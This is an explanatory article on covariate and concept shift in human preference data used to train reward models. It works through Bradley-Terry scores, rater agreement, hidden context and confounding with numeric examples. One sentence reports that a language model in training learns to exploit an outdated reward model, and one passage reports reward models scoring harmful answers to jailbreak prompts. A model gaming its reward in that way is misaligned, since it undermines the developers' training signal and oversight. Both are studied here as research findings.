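# Covariate shift and concept shift in human preference data

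## Preference data, and why a new domain often has no labels

Human preference data are records of people choosing between answers. A person reads a question and two answers, usually both written by an AI model, and marks the better one. Companies that build chatbots collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer according to how those people would probably judge it. They then use the scores to train the chatbot.

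Suppose a developer has built a reward model from crowd workers' choices about everyday questions, and a hospital wants to use it to score answers for its doctors. The everyday questions might resemble the requests that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gathered from users of OpenAI's models. Nearly half of those requests were for a piece of writing and about a tenth were for brainstorming; one illustrative prompt is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Doctors ask different questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to pairs of models, and one clinician described a healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and unremarkable lab results and asked for the next step in the workup.

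The questions are different, and the people judging the answers may be too. A doctor can spot a wrong dose that a crowd worker would miss. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did not expect their crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A doctor may also want a terse answer where a crowd worker wants a patient explanation, and may know things about the case that the prompt leaves out. But the two groups may want much the same things. When MedArena's clinicians gave a reason for their choice, about a third named depth and detail and only about a fifth named accuracy, and plenty of lay people like detail too. A new domain can bring new questions, new judgments or both, and the hospital cannot tell which it faces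 from the crowd workers' choices alone.

### From comparisons to scores

One item of preference data, called a comparison, consists of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a record of which answer a person chose. The person is the rater, and the recorded choice is the label. Some interfaces offer two buttons, and others offer a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Most developers reduce the result to a winner and a loser before training. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives two reasons for using comparisons. Many requests, such as one for a poem, have no correct answer, and people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one. *ProMedical* (2026) points out that, in medicine, recording only the winner loses information about how much better it was and what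 trade-off between safety and helpfulness decided the choice.

Raters looking at the same pair do not all choose alike, so a reward model has to learn a proportion. The choice probability of a pair is the share of a given group of raters who would choose the first answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties this proportion to scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, it reads:

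P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the exponent is −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the labels. The penalty for each comparison is −log of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. This is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. If 73 of 100 raters choose answer A from a pair, widening A's lead lowers the penalty on 73 labels and raises it on the other 27. The total is smallest when A leads by almost exactly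 1, where the formula gives a 73% probability of choosing A. With enough data, the scores therefore encode the choice probabilities of the particular people who supplied the labels.

Giving each answer a single score is a strong simplification. No set of scores can represent a group that favours A over B, B over C and C over A, and Lambert lists such cycles among the ways real preferences depart from the theory. The formula can still work well within its training domain. When Bai and colleagues compared score differences with raters' choices, their reward model trained only on helpfulness data predicted very accurately how often raters preferred each answer. But they qualified this result, saying that the scores deserve trust "at least on-distribution with the training set", meaning on material like the training data, and for users whom the crowd workers represent well. The hospital may meet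 neither condition.

A developer can put a finished reward model to work without changing the chatbot at all. In best-of-n selection, which Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, used in many of their experiments, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top scorer. The other common method is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Ouyang and colleagues had their model write an answer to a customer's prompt, scored the answer, and used an algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely in future. In its basic form, the training maximises the average of

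r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Developers need the penalty because optimisation amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer, training pushes the language model towards it. For example, if the crowd workers' reward model overrates soothing but vague advice about seizures, the hospital's chatbot learns to write that kind of advice.

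### Source domain, target domain and the missing choices

The source domain is the inputs and raters that a developer's labelled comparisons come from. The target domain is the inputs and people the developer wants the model for. In the hospital case, the source is everyday prompts and crowd workers, and the target is clinical prompts and doctors. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the standard set-up, with labelled preference data in the source and prompts and responses without preference labels in the target. One of its tests goes from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and another goes from questions for engineers to questions about cooking.

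Unlabelled data from the target domain are easy to collect. A hospital could log a thousand questions from its doctors and have a model write two answers to each in an afternoon, but it would still have no record of which answer in each pair people prefer.

The obvious obstacle is the price of experts. Crowd raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) earned $14 an hour. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering attorneys nearly thirty times as much to teach and grade models. Medical labels can cost far less. For *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues found 7,034 medical comparisons among 103,575 general ones and had three physicians judge each afresh. That work and the physicians' review of written grading criteria took 632 hours and cost $15,172.80 at $24 an hour. At the attorneys' rate, the same hours would have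 cost about $253,000.

Fifteen thousand dollars is not much for an AI company, so expense alone does not explain why labels are missing. But the company would have to pay again for each new target domain, and every specialty, language and type of task could be one. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues also note that developers should ideally collect fresh labels periodically, because a language model in training learns to exploit the old reward model. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Collecting preferences from volunteers is slow. MedArena gathered 1,571 from 357 clinicians in about eight months, whereas Bai and colleagues' first dataset had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone.

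For small languages, it is hard to find raters at all. Unlabelled text exists in many languages, if only as religious texts, but a preference label needs a person who reads the language well and has time to judge. Even OpenAssistant, a public dataset built to be multilingual, had so little data in most languages that Wu, Balashankar and colleagues used only its English, Spanish and Russian parts. The prompts and answers in Ouyang and colleagues' dataset were over 96% English. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes the same imbalance between easy and hard tasks, since evaluating a full-length article takes much more effort than rating a short summary.

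Privacy is a separate barrier that more funding does not remove. MedArena asks clinicians not to enter protected health information, because the public interfaces to the models do not comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. The most realistic clinical prompts are full of patient details, which makes them the hardest to show to outside raters. A dataset without protected health information may therefore lack some of the facts that a doctor's judgment would depend on.

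Some developers create substitute labels. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a paper on models that read medical images, describes a common method, which treats an existing reference answer as the preferred answer without asking an expert to compare. Reference answers in medicine tend to be short and structured, while models tend to write long explanations. In the paper's experiments, the trained model copied the length of the references without becoming more accurate.

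### How often raters in the same group agree

Even a hospital that paid for its own labels would find that raters disagree on some pairs. The usual measure of this is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters judging the same pair choose the same answer. With two options and no ties, raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

The contractors Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whom they had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Lyu and colleagues' data, two physicians picked at random agreed no more often, about 70% of the time. All three physicians chose the same answer on 55.2% of the answer pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees, so the rate is 0.552 + 0.448/3.

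Agreement rates vary with the material. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% on the easiest. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from one reader noticing things another had missed, although discussion also tends to make people conform. Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when they were asked for one overall preference.

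Some of the disagreement comes from individuals changing their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of their own pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the scale allowed ties, which leaves more room for a mismatch than a two-way choice does. Still, if one person's judgments vary this much, we shouldn't expect two people to agree perfectly.

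Ties make some published disagreement rates impossible to compare. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison, and found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. They used a five-point scale with a tie option, so this rate does not mean that they agreed no more often than chance.

An agreement rate is also an average over pairs of responses, so different patterns of disagreement can produce the same rate. If a share p of the group would choose response A, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 73% could mean that the group splits 84 to 16 on every pair, or that it is unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model can learn a majority preference for every pair in the first case, but for fewer than half of them in the second.

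If two groups had identical choice probabilities, raters from different groups would agree as often as raters from the same group, which in practice is around 70 to 75% of the time. A claim that two groups judge differently therefore has to be measured against that rate rather than against perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. That is ten points below the 73% among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, but the two teams used different prompts and answers, so harder pairs could account for some of the gap. To separate ordinary disagreement from a real difference between groups, researchers need several raters from each group to label the same pairs, and they need every individual label. Few datasets offer this. Of the four that Jha examined, one had only a single participant for each conversation, and another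 was released with only combined scores.

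## Two ways preference data can change between domains

Probability theory gives an exact way to separate a change in the hospital's questions from a change in the judgments. Write x for the input, which is the prompt together with both answers in the order the rater sees them, and y for the choice, "first" or "second". The probability that a given input turns up and receives a given choice is a product:

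P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often the input x occurs. P(y | x) is the probability of the choice y given that input, and when y = "first" it is the choice probability. The doctors' questions and the models that answer them determine P(x), while the judges and their instructions determine P(y | x).

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a joint distribution P(x, y) over a shared set of possible inputs and labels. If two domains differ, at least one of the two factors must differ. With S for the source and T for the target:

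- Covariate shift: P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), while P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x) for every input x.
- Concept shift: P_S(y | x) ≠ P_T(y | x) for at least some inputs x.

A shift is mixed when the choice probabilities and the mix of inputs both change.

"Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases are distributed differently from the whole population. Shimodaira corrected for this by giving more weight to the observations that the sample under-represents. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, illustrates covariate shift with a public smoking ban. The ban changes how much people smoke, but a person with given habits still runs the same risk of lung cancer, so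 a model that predicts risk from habits stays valid. The example works only because Storkey sets passive smoking aside. A ban would presumably reduce that too, and the same habits would then carry a lower risk than before, which is a concept shift.

Researchers have not always used these terms in the same way. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compares published definitions of covariate shift. Most require P(y | x) to stay the same, but one requires it to change. The paper adopts the definition above and proposes the term "concept shift" for what most people had called concept drift.

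Moreno-Torres and colleagues use a narrower definition of concept shift than the one above, because they also require P(x) to stay the same. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, use the same narrow definition under the older name. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave no name to shifts in which both P(x) and the choice probabilities change. They thought such shifts were rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Their claim of rarity now looks doubtful. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that real shifts combine both changes, and the hospital would risk both at once. It is therefore more useful to speak of concept shift whenever choice probabilities change, whether or not the mix of inputs changes too.

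The input x has to include the answers as well as the prompt. Suppose the hospital's prompts were identical to the source's, but a newer model wrote the answers, and its longer answers were better than the old model's. Raters would then choose the longer answer more often. If x were only the prompt, this would look like a change in the raters' judgment, but when x includes the answers, it is a covariate shift.

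Concept shift can occur without any individual changing their mind, because the choice probability belongs to a group and the group's make-up can change. If half the raters would choose the longer answer of some pair 90% of the time and the other half would choose it 30% of the time, the group's choice probability is 60%. If raters of the first kind make up only a fifth of the group, it drops to 42%. New instructions can also cause concept shift in a fixed group of people, who may choose differently when asked which answer is safer than when asked which is more helpful.

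### Why overall rates mislead

The two shifts are easy to confuse, as a small example shows. Suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and is either an everyday pair (type A) or a medical pair (type B). In the source, 30% of raters choose the longer answer on each everyday pair, and 80% choose it on each medical pair. Everyday pairs make up 90% of the source, so the longer answer wins 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35% of the time.

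In the target, 80% of pairs are medical. If the target raters have the same choice probabilities as the source raters on every pair, the longer answer wins 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% of the time. This is double the source rate only because the target has a larger share of medical pairs. Someone comparing just the two totals might wrongly conclude that doctors like long answers and crowd workers don't.

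Now suppose the target raters choose the longer answer on medical pairs only 40% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%, three points above the source rate. But on the medical pairs, which make up four-fifths of the target's data, the majority now favours the shorter answer instead of the longer one.

A reward model that has learned the source judgments perfectly scores the shorter answer higher on everyday pairs and the longer one higher on medical pairs. In the source, the answer it scores higher matches a random rater's choice 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71% of the time. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each version of the target.

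| | Medical pairs | Longer answer chosen on everyday pairs | Longer answer chosen on medical pairs | Longer answer chosen overall | Source model matches rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 30% | 80% | 35% | 71% |
| Target, same judgments | 80% | 30% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Target, changed judgments | 80% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 46% |

The model performs better than it did in its original domain where the overall rate doubles, but worse than chance where the rate barely changes. In the latter case, a model with access to the new judgments would match 62% of choices.

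Covariate shift can still make a model less accurate. A model that cannot tell medical pairs from everyday ones would learn from the source only that people usually prefer shorter answers. It would match 65% of choices in the source and 30% in the target, even though people's judgments are the same in both. Storkey argues that a change in the inputs matters only for models too simple to capture P(y | x). In this case, the developer could repair the model using only the source labels.

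Totals from published datasets are just as hard to interpret. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in six preference datasets. The rate ranged from 59% in Anthropic's helpfulness data to 34% in RAIL, which applies several responsible-AI criteria. But the datasets also differed in many other ways. Prompts averaged 162 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 565 in HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, while preferred answers averaged 56 and 389 tokens, respectively. Anthropic's raters picked one of two answers, whereas several people gave graded preferences for each HelpSteer3 pair. Matching totals are no more informative. The longer answer won 56% of the time in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, although people labeled the first and GPT-4 labeled the second.

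In the same paper, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels agreed with 61% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while one trained on Anthropic's data agreed with 73%. Le and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the prompts, the style of the answers or the labelling alone, because all three vary together in their tests.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures traits of answers beyond simple length, and its results have the same ambiguity. On its scale of preference strength, where positive numbers mean raters favour a trait, verbosity scores 0.34 in MultiPref but only 0.16 in general "arena" data, which come from people comparing chatbots. Politeness scores 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.01 in the arena data. Arena users may care less about politeness, or they may write prompts for which politeness hardly matters.

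### Noise, rating scales and label frequencies

Two groups can also produce different labels because one is less careful. Suppose a share ε of a group's choices are coin tosses and the rest follow the old choice probability p. The new choice probability is

p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε/2

If half the choices are random, 80% becomes 65% and 30% becomes 40%. This noise moves both rates towards 50% but never past it, so no amount of it could turn the 80% on medical pairs into 40%.

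Noisier choices are technically a concept shift, since the choice probability has changed. But they do much less harm than a reversal, because the majority still favours the same answer in every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% choice probability corresponds to a score lead of about 1.39. If noise halves every lead, this one falls to 0.69 and the probability to 67%, but the ranking of answers stays the same. Best-of-n selection would therefore pick the same winner. In reinforcement learning, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty β, so training would change the hospital's chatbot less, but not in the wrong direction.

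Averages over a whole type of pair can hide the difference between noise and reversal, so a researcher has to look at choice probabilities pair by pair to tell them apart. For example, the source's 80% on medical pairs could also arise if every rater chose the longer answer on four-fifths of the pairs and the shorter answer on the rest. Target raters might find the first group hard to judge and choose almost at random, with 51% still favouring the longer answer, but all choose the shorter answer on the remaining pairs. The average over all medical pairs would then drop to 0.8 × 51%, or about 41%. That is close to the figure in the reversal example, even though the majority has not switched sides on any pair.

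How often people change their own answers gives some idea of how much noise to expect. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), more than 400 participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the left-right order and the order of the patients' details shuffled. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. We would expect this pattern from noise, which matters most when the options are close, although these participants were choosing between patients rather than chatbot answers.

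Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session. The models for two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Steady noise would lower agreement equally at any gap, so not all of the switching was noise. Some participants seem to have moved to a simpler rule that used fewer of the patients' details, while others just varied. A switch on one pair looks the same in either case, so the difference was visible only across a whole session of choices. Even then, a simpler rule could come from settled reflection or from boredom with the task.

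Differences in how people use a rating scale are easier to remove. One group may score answers anywhere from 2 to 10 while another gives almost everything a 7 or an 8, even though both would rank the answers identically. Reducing the ratings to a winner and a loser, as is usual for preference data, removes this difference because stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the winner. Storkey describes a similar problem with inputs, where the measuring system changes but the thing measured stays the same, as when two cameras record one scene at different brightness. Storkey calls this "domain shift", a term other authors use for any difference between domains.

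Converting scores to preferences doesn't remove every effect of scale use. If a developer averages several raters' scores before picking the winner, raters who use a wider range of scores have more influence on the result. Suppose one rater gives the longer answer 9 and the shorter 5, and two others give them 6 and 7. The longer answer wins on average, 7 to 6.3, although two of the three raters prefer the shorter one. Dropping ties causes another problem. Le and colleagues dropped every pair with equal scores because such pairs have no winner. But a group that uses a narrow range of scores has more ties, particularly on close calls, so dropping them leaves that group with an easier set of pairs and turns a difference in scale use into a difference in P(x).

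Textbook lists of shifts usually include label shift, also called prior probability shift, in which the label frequencies P(y) change while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for a given label, stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues confine it to problems where the label causes the input. For instance, diseases cause symptoms, so during a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu don't change. In preference data, the input causes the label, because the rater reads the answers and then chooses.

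The frequency of the labels can hardly change between domains. If the interface shows each pair in random order, an answer that raters prefer with probability p is equally likely to appear first or second. The label "first" then has frequency ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p), which is one half for any p, so all three rows of the table above would have 50% "first" labels. The 35%, 70% and 38% are the rates at which a kind of answer wins, which depend on both P(x) and P(y | x). Some raters favor whichever answer comes first, and this tendency might differ between groups. Since x includes the order of the answers, that would be a difference in P(y | x).

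### Inputs the source never contained

Both definitions compare choice probabilities at the same input, so they apply only to inputs that occur in both domains. Hardly any prompt occurs twice word for word, so in practice "the same input" has to mean the same kind of input. In the example, 10% of the source pairs were medical, which was enough to define the source raters' 80%, but many real sources might have no medical pairs.

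If the source never produces an input x, P_S(y | x) is undefined there, because the ratio P_S(x, y) / P_S(x) is zero over zero. More data from the same source would not help. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two domains only on inputs common to both. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that if the target includes inputs the source cannot produce, the average of P_S(y | x) over the target can take arbitrary values, and so can a measure of concept shift built on it.

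If the source has no medical pairs, the target is still 80% medical, and target raters choose the longer answer on 40% of medical pairs, the size of the concept shift is undetermined. One established measure of concept shift averages the gap between the source and target raters' choice probabilities over the target's inputs. Everyday pairs contribute nothing because the two groups agree on them. Medical pairs contribute 0.8 × |v − 0.4|, where v is the probability that source raters would choose the longer answer on a medical pair. The source distribution does not determine v, so the concept shift could be anywhere from 0 (if v is 0.4) to 0.48 (if v is 1), and more everyday labels would not narrow this range.

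Chen and Xia propose a replacement that stays defined. They match source inputs with target inputs through optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with as little total movement as possible, so most matched inputs are close together. An extra term in the objective makes the matching unique. They then compare the source and target labels in each match and average the differences.

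The result is well defined, but the hospital cannot use it to learn whether doctors and crowd workers judge differently. In the example without medical source pairs, the method has to match the target's medical pairs with everyday ones, where 30% of source raters choose the longer answer. If the target raters choose the longer answer on 80% of medical pairs, as the source raters would have done, the measured concept shift is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If they choose it on only 40%, the measure falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Unchanged judgments thus score five times as high as changed ones. This suits Chen and Xia's purpose, which is to bound a model's error in the target, because a model that has seen only everyday pairs and extends their pattern to medicine will do worse when judgments are unchanged.

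If the source data contains no medical pairs, the claim that doctors have the same preferences as the crowd workers depends on how the crowd workers would have judged questions they never saw. The claim may well be true, and it could be tested by showing the crowd workers some medical pairs. Until then it is an assumption, and Kouw and Loog point out that any method that relies on such an assumption will fail in some setting where the assumption is false.

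The claim is also vaguer than it looks, because its truth depends on what the worker is supposed to know. A crowd worker might see two answers about a first seizure and choose the one with a dangerous dose because it reads better, but reject it at once if a note pointed out the error. Whether the worker and the doctor have the same preferences depends on which of these choices counts as the worker's judgment.

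## When a difference in judgment is a missing piece of input

A note about the dangerous dose would change the crowd worker's choice without changing what the worker cares about. If the recorded prompt includes the note, the choices made with and without it belong to different inputs. If the prompt omits it, both choices belong to the same input, and the choice probability for that input seems to depend on who is choosing. So whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what the developer recorded.

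Write z for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the recorded input x. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The choice probability for x is an average of the choice probabilities at each value of z, weighted by how often that value accompanies x. Suppose P(y | x, z) is the same in the source and the target, but P(z | x) is not. An analyst who sees only x will find a concept shift, while an analyst who sees both x and z will find a covariate shift. Both are right about their own data.

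*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls z hidden context. The term covers anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, including the rater's identity, facts that only the rater can see, the criterion the rater applies, and momentary lapses.

### Leaving out the rater

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the company ends up training the chatbot to mention the grant less.

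Suppose that one of two answers about paying for college leaves out the grant, and that high-income students choose this answer 90% of the time and low-income students 20% of the time. If 80% of the customers are high-income, the overall probability of choosing it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If the company then sells the chatbot to a school district where only 30% of students are high-income, the probability falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. The majority now prefers the other answer, even though preferences within each income group are unchanged. If the company had recorded income, it could have calculated the 41% from its old labels and the district's income figures, without collecting new comparisons.

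The 76% alone would not have been enough to predict the district's figure. If every student, rich or poor, chose the answer 76% of the time, the company would see the same 76%, but the district's figure would also be 76%. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know which students made which choices. It must also record the right trait, and how well personal traits predict real choices has to be tested with data.

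A reward model without income in its input must give each answer the same score for everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average share of choices an answer wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

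This ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of choices against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most raters prefer A.

One could defend B as a compromise, since no rater ranks it last and 40% rank A last, but B's lead depends on C being in the data. If the developer stops collecting comparisons with C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and the reward model ranks A first. This is a pure covariate shift, since only the mix of pairs has changed. It still reverses the ranking, because a single score per answer cannot represent both types of rater.

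The Borda count also ignores how much people care. If information about the grant is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to a high-income student, who finds it annoying, including it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Yet 76% of choices go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary training does recover it if hidden context disturbs the value of every answer independently and in the same way. Simple carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but income does not, because it matters a great deal for answers about the grant and very little for most others. Average benefit is also not obviously the right goal, since it gives extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which they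 warn could be dangerous.

The paper also tests whether hidden context affects reward models trained on real data. In Bai and colleagues' dataset, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the pairs gets no input showing which criterion applied to each. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

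They then trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers. They attribute the rest to hidden context. Differences between answers accounted for 0.89 of the variation with the helpfulness labels, 0.77 with the harmlessness labels and 0.53 with the two combined, so hiding the criterion had a visible effect.

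A developer could use this measure as a warning sign, but it has two limitations. Carelessness lowers the value just as hidden context does, so a low value does not mean that better records would explain the disagreement. And a high value in the source is weak evidence about the target. If all the source raters have high incomes, income causes no variation in their choices, so the measure cannot show that low-income raters would choose differently.

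Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that giving each answer its own range of scores discards information about who holds which view. Suppose half the users like answers A and B but not C, and the other half like only C. All three answers then have the same range of scores. But a chatbot that gives A and then B fails the second group twice, while one that gives B and then C pleases each group once. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters little when a model is judged on one output at a time. It matters more to a developer who wants to adjust to a new mix of raters, because the developer needs to know which group gave which scores.

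### When the people who ask also judge

Doctors and lay people often ask different questions, whereas the two types of student in the college example might ask the same ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a chatbot whose users include medical experts. The experts ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they are also more inclined to like detailed answers. Expertise therefore affects both the input and the choice, so it confounds the relation between them.

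Suppose clinicians ask 90% of the questions about rare drug interactions, and each user judges the answers to their own questions, as in MedArena. Clinicians choose the more detailed answer 85% of the time and lay users 35% of the time, so the more detailed answer wins 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% of the recorded comparisons. If the developer instead showed the same pairs of answers to a random sample of all users, 5% of whom are clinicians, it would win 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 35% = 37.5%. A developer who knows only the 80% figure might conclude that people want detailed answers about drug interactions. A pharmacy that used the reward model for its customers' questions would then give them detailed answers when most of them prefer less detail.

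Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each item as a treatment and the rater's choice as its outcome, as in a drug trial. We want to know what people would choose if shown any given item, but each person sees only a few. Three assumptions are enough to bridge this gap:

- The recorded label is the choice that the person really would make on that item.
- Nothing that affects people's choices also affects which items they see.
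- Every item has some chance of appearing in the data.

The second assumption tends to fail when raters write their own prompts, but assigning items to raters at random would make it hold. The third, taken literally, can't realistically hold for text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two others. They assume that a limited set of features, such as an answer's topic, length and factual accuracy, captures everything about the text that affects choices, and that every combination of those features can occur. If there are different types of rater, each type must have some chance of seeing every combination. The two researchers note that these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several different settings might allow weaker ones.

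Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment shows what happens when raters of one type see only one type of prompt. In Bai and colleagues' original data, raters who judged helpfulness saw one set of prompts and raters who judged harmlessness saw another. The experiment uses a version of this data to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair had a label for each criterion. Its six training sets each had 30,000 comparisons and differed in how often the criterion matched the prompt's original set. At 100% the criterion always matched, as in the original data, and at 50% it was unrelated to the prompt's original set.

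All their reward models received the criterion as an input, so it was no longer hidden. The plain version added it to the other inputs. The adversarial version learned text features that a second network could not use to predict the criterion, and scored those features separately for each criterion. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly on new pairs.

| Criterion matches prompt set in training | Plain, matched pairs | Plain, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs |
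|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

In the bottom row, both models did little better than chance on mismatched pairs, even though their input specified which criterion to apply. Recording the missing variable is therefore not enough if the target contains combinations of that variable and other inputs that never appear in the source. A hospital could label every rater "doctor" or "crowd worker" and still have no data on how crowd workers judge clinical questions that only doctors saw.

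Making a tenth of the training comparisons mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy on such pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the gain it made with full mixing. The experiment was easier than real life in that the developer knew each rater's criterion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that in practice developers could ask raters to explain their choices, or could infer raters' aims from their background and past behaviour.

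A second experiment shows that a model can fail in a similar way even when judgments do not change. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers from UltraFeedback that already had ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest, then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs of the same kind, but on only 59.7% of pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Such pairs are harder anyway, and the model was right on only 64.5% of them when the two ratings were uncorrelated in training. But its accuracy on them fell further as the correlation rose, to 57.8% at 0.9. A developer who saw that drop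 in a new domain might conclude that preferences had changed, when the training data had too few pairs that showed which quality mattered more.

### Leaving out the circumstances

Sometimes the missing variable is a fact about the user's situation. Take the question "Can I record a phone call without telling the other person?" In New York the answer is generally yes if you are on the call, while California generally requires everyone on the call to consent. Suppose a developer shows lawyers in both states the same two answers, one yes and one no, and each lawyer has local clients in mind. Nearly all the New York lawyers would choose "yes" and nearly all the California lawyers would choose "no". If the prompt does not mention the state, the concept shift between the two groups is about as large as it can be.

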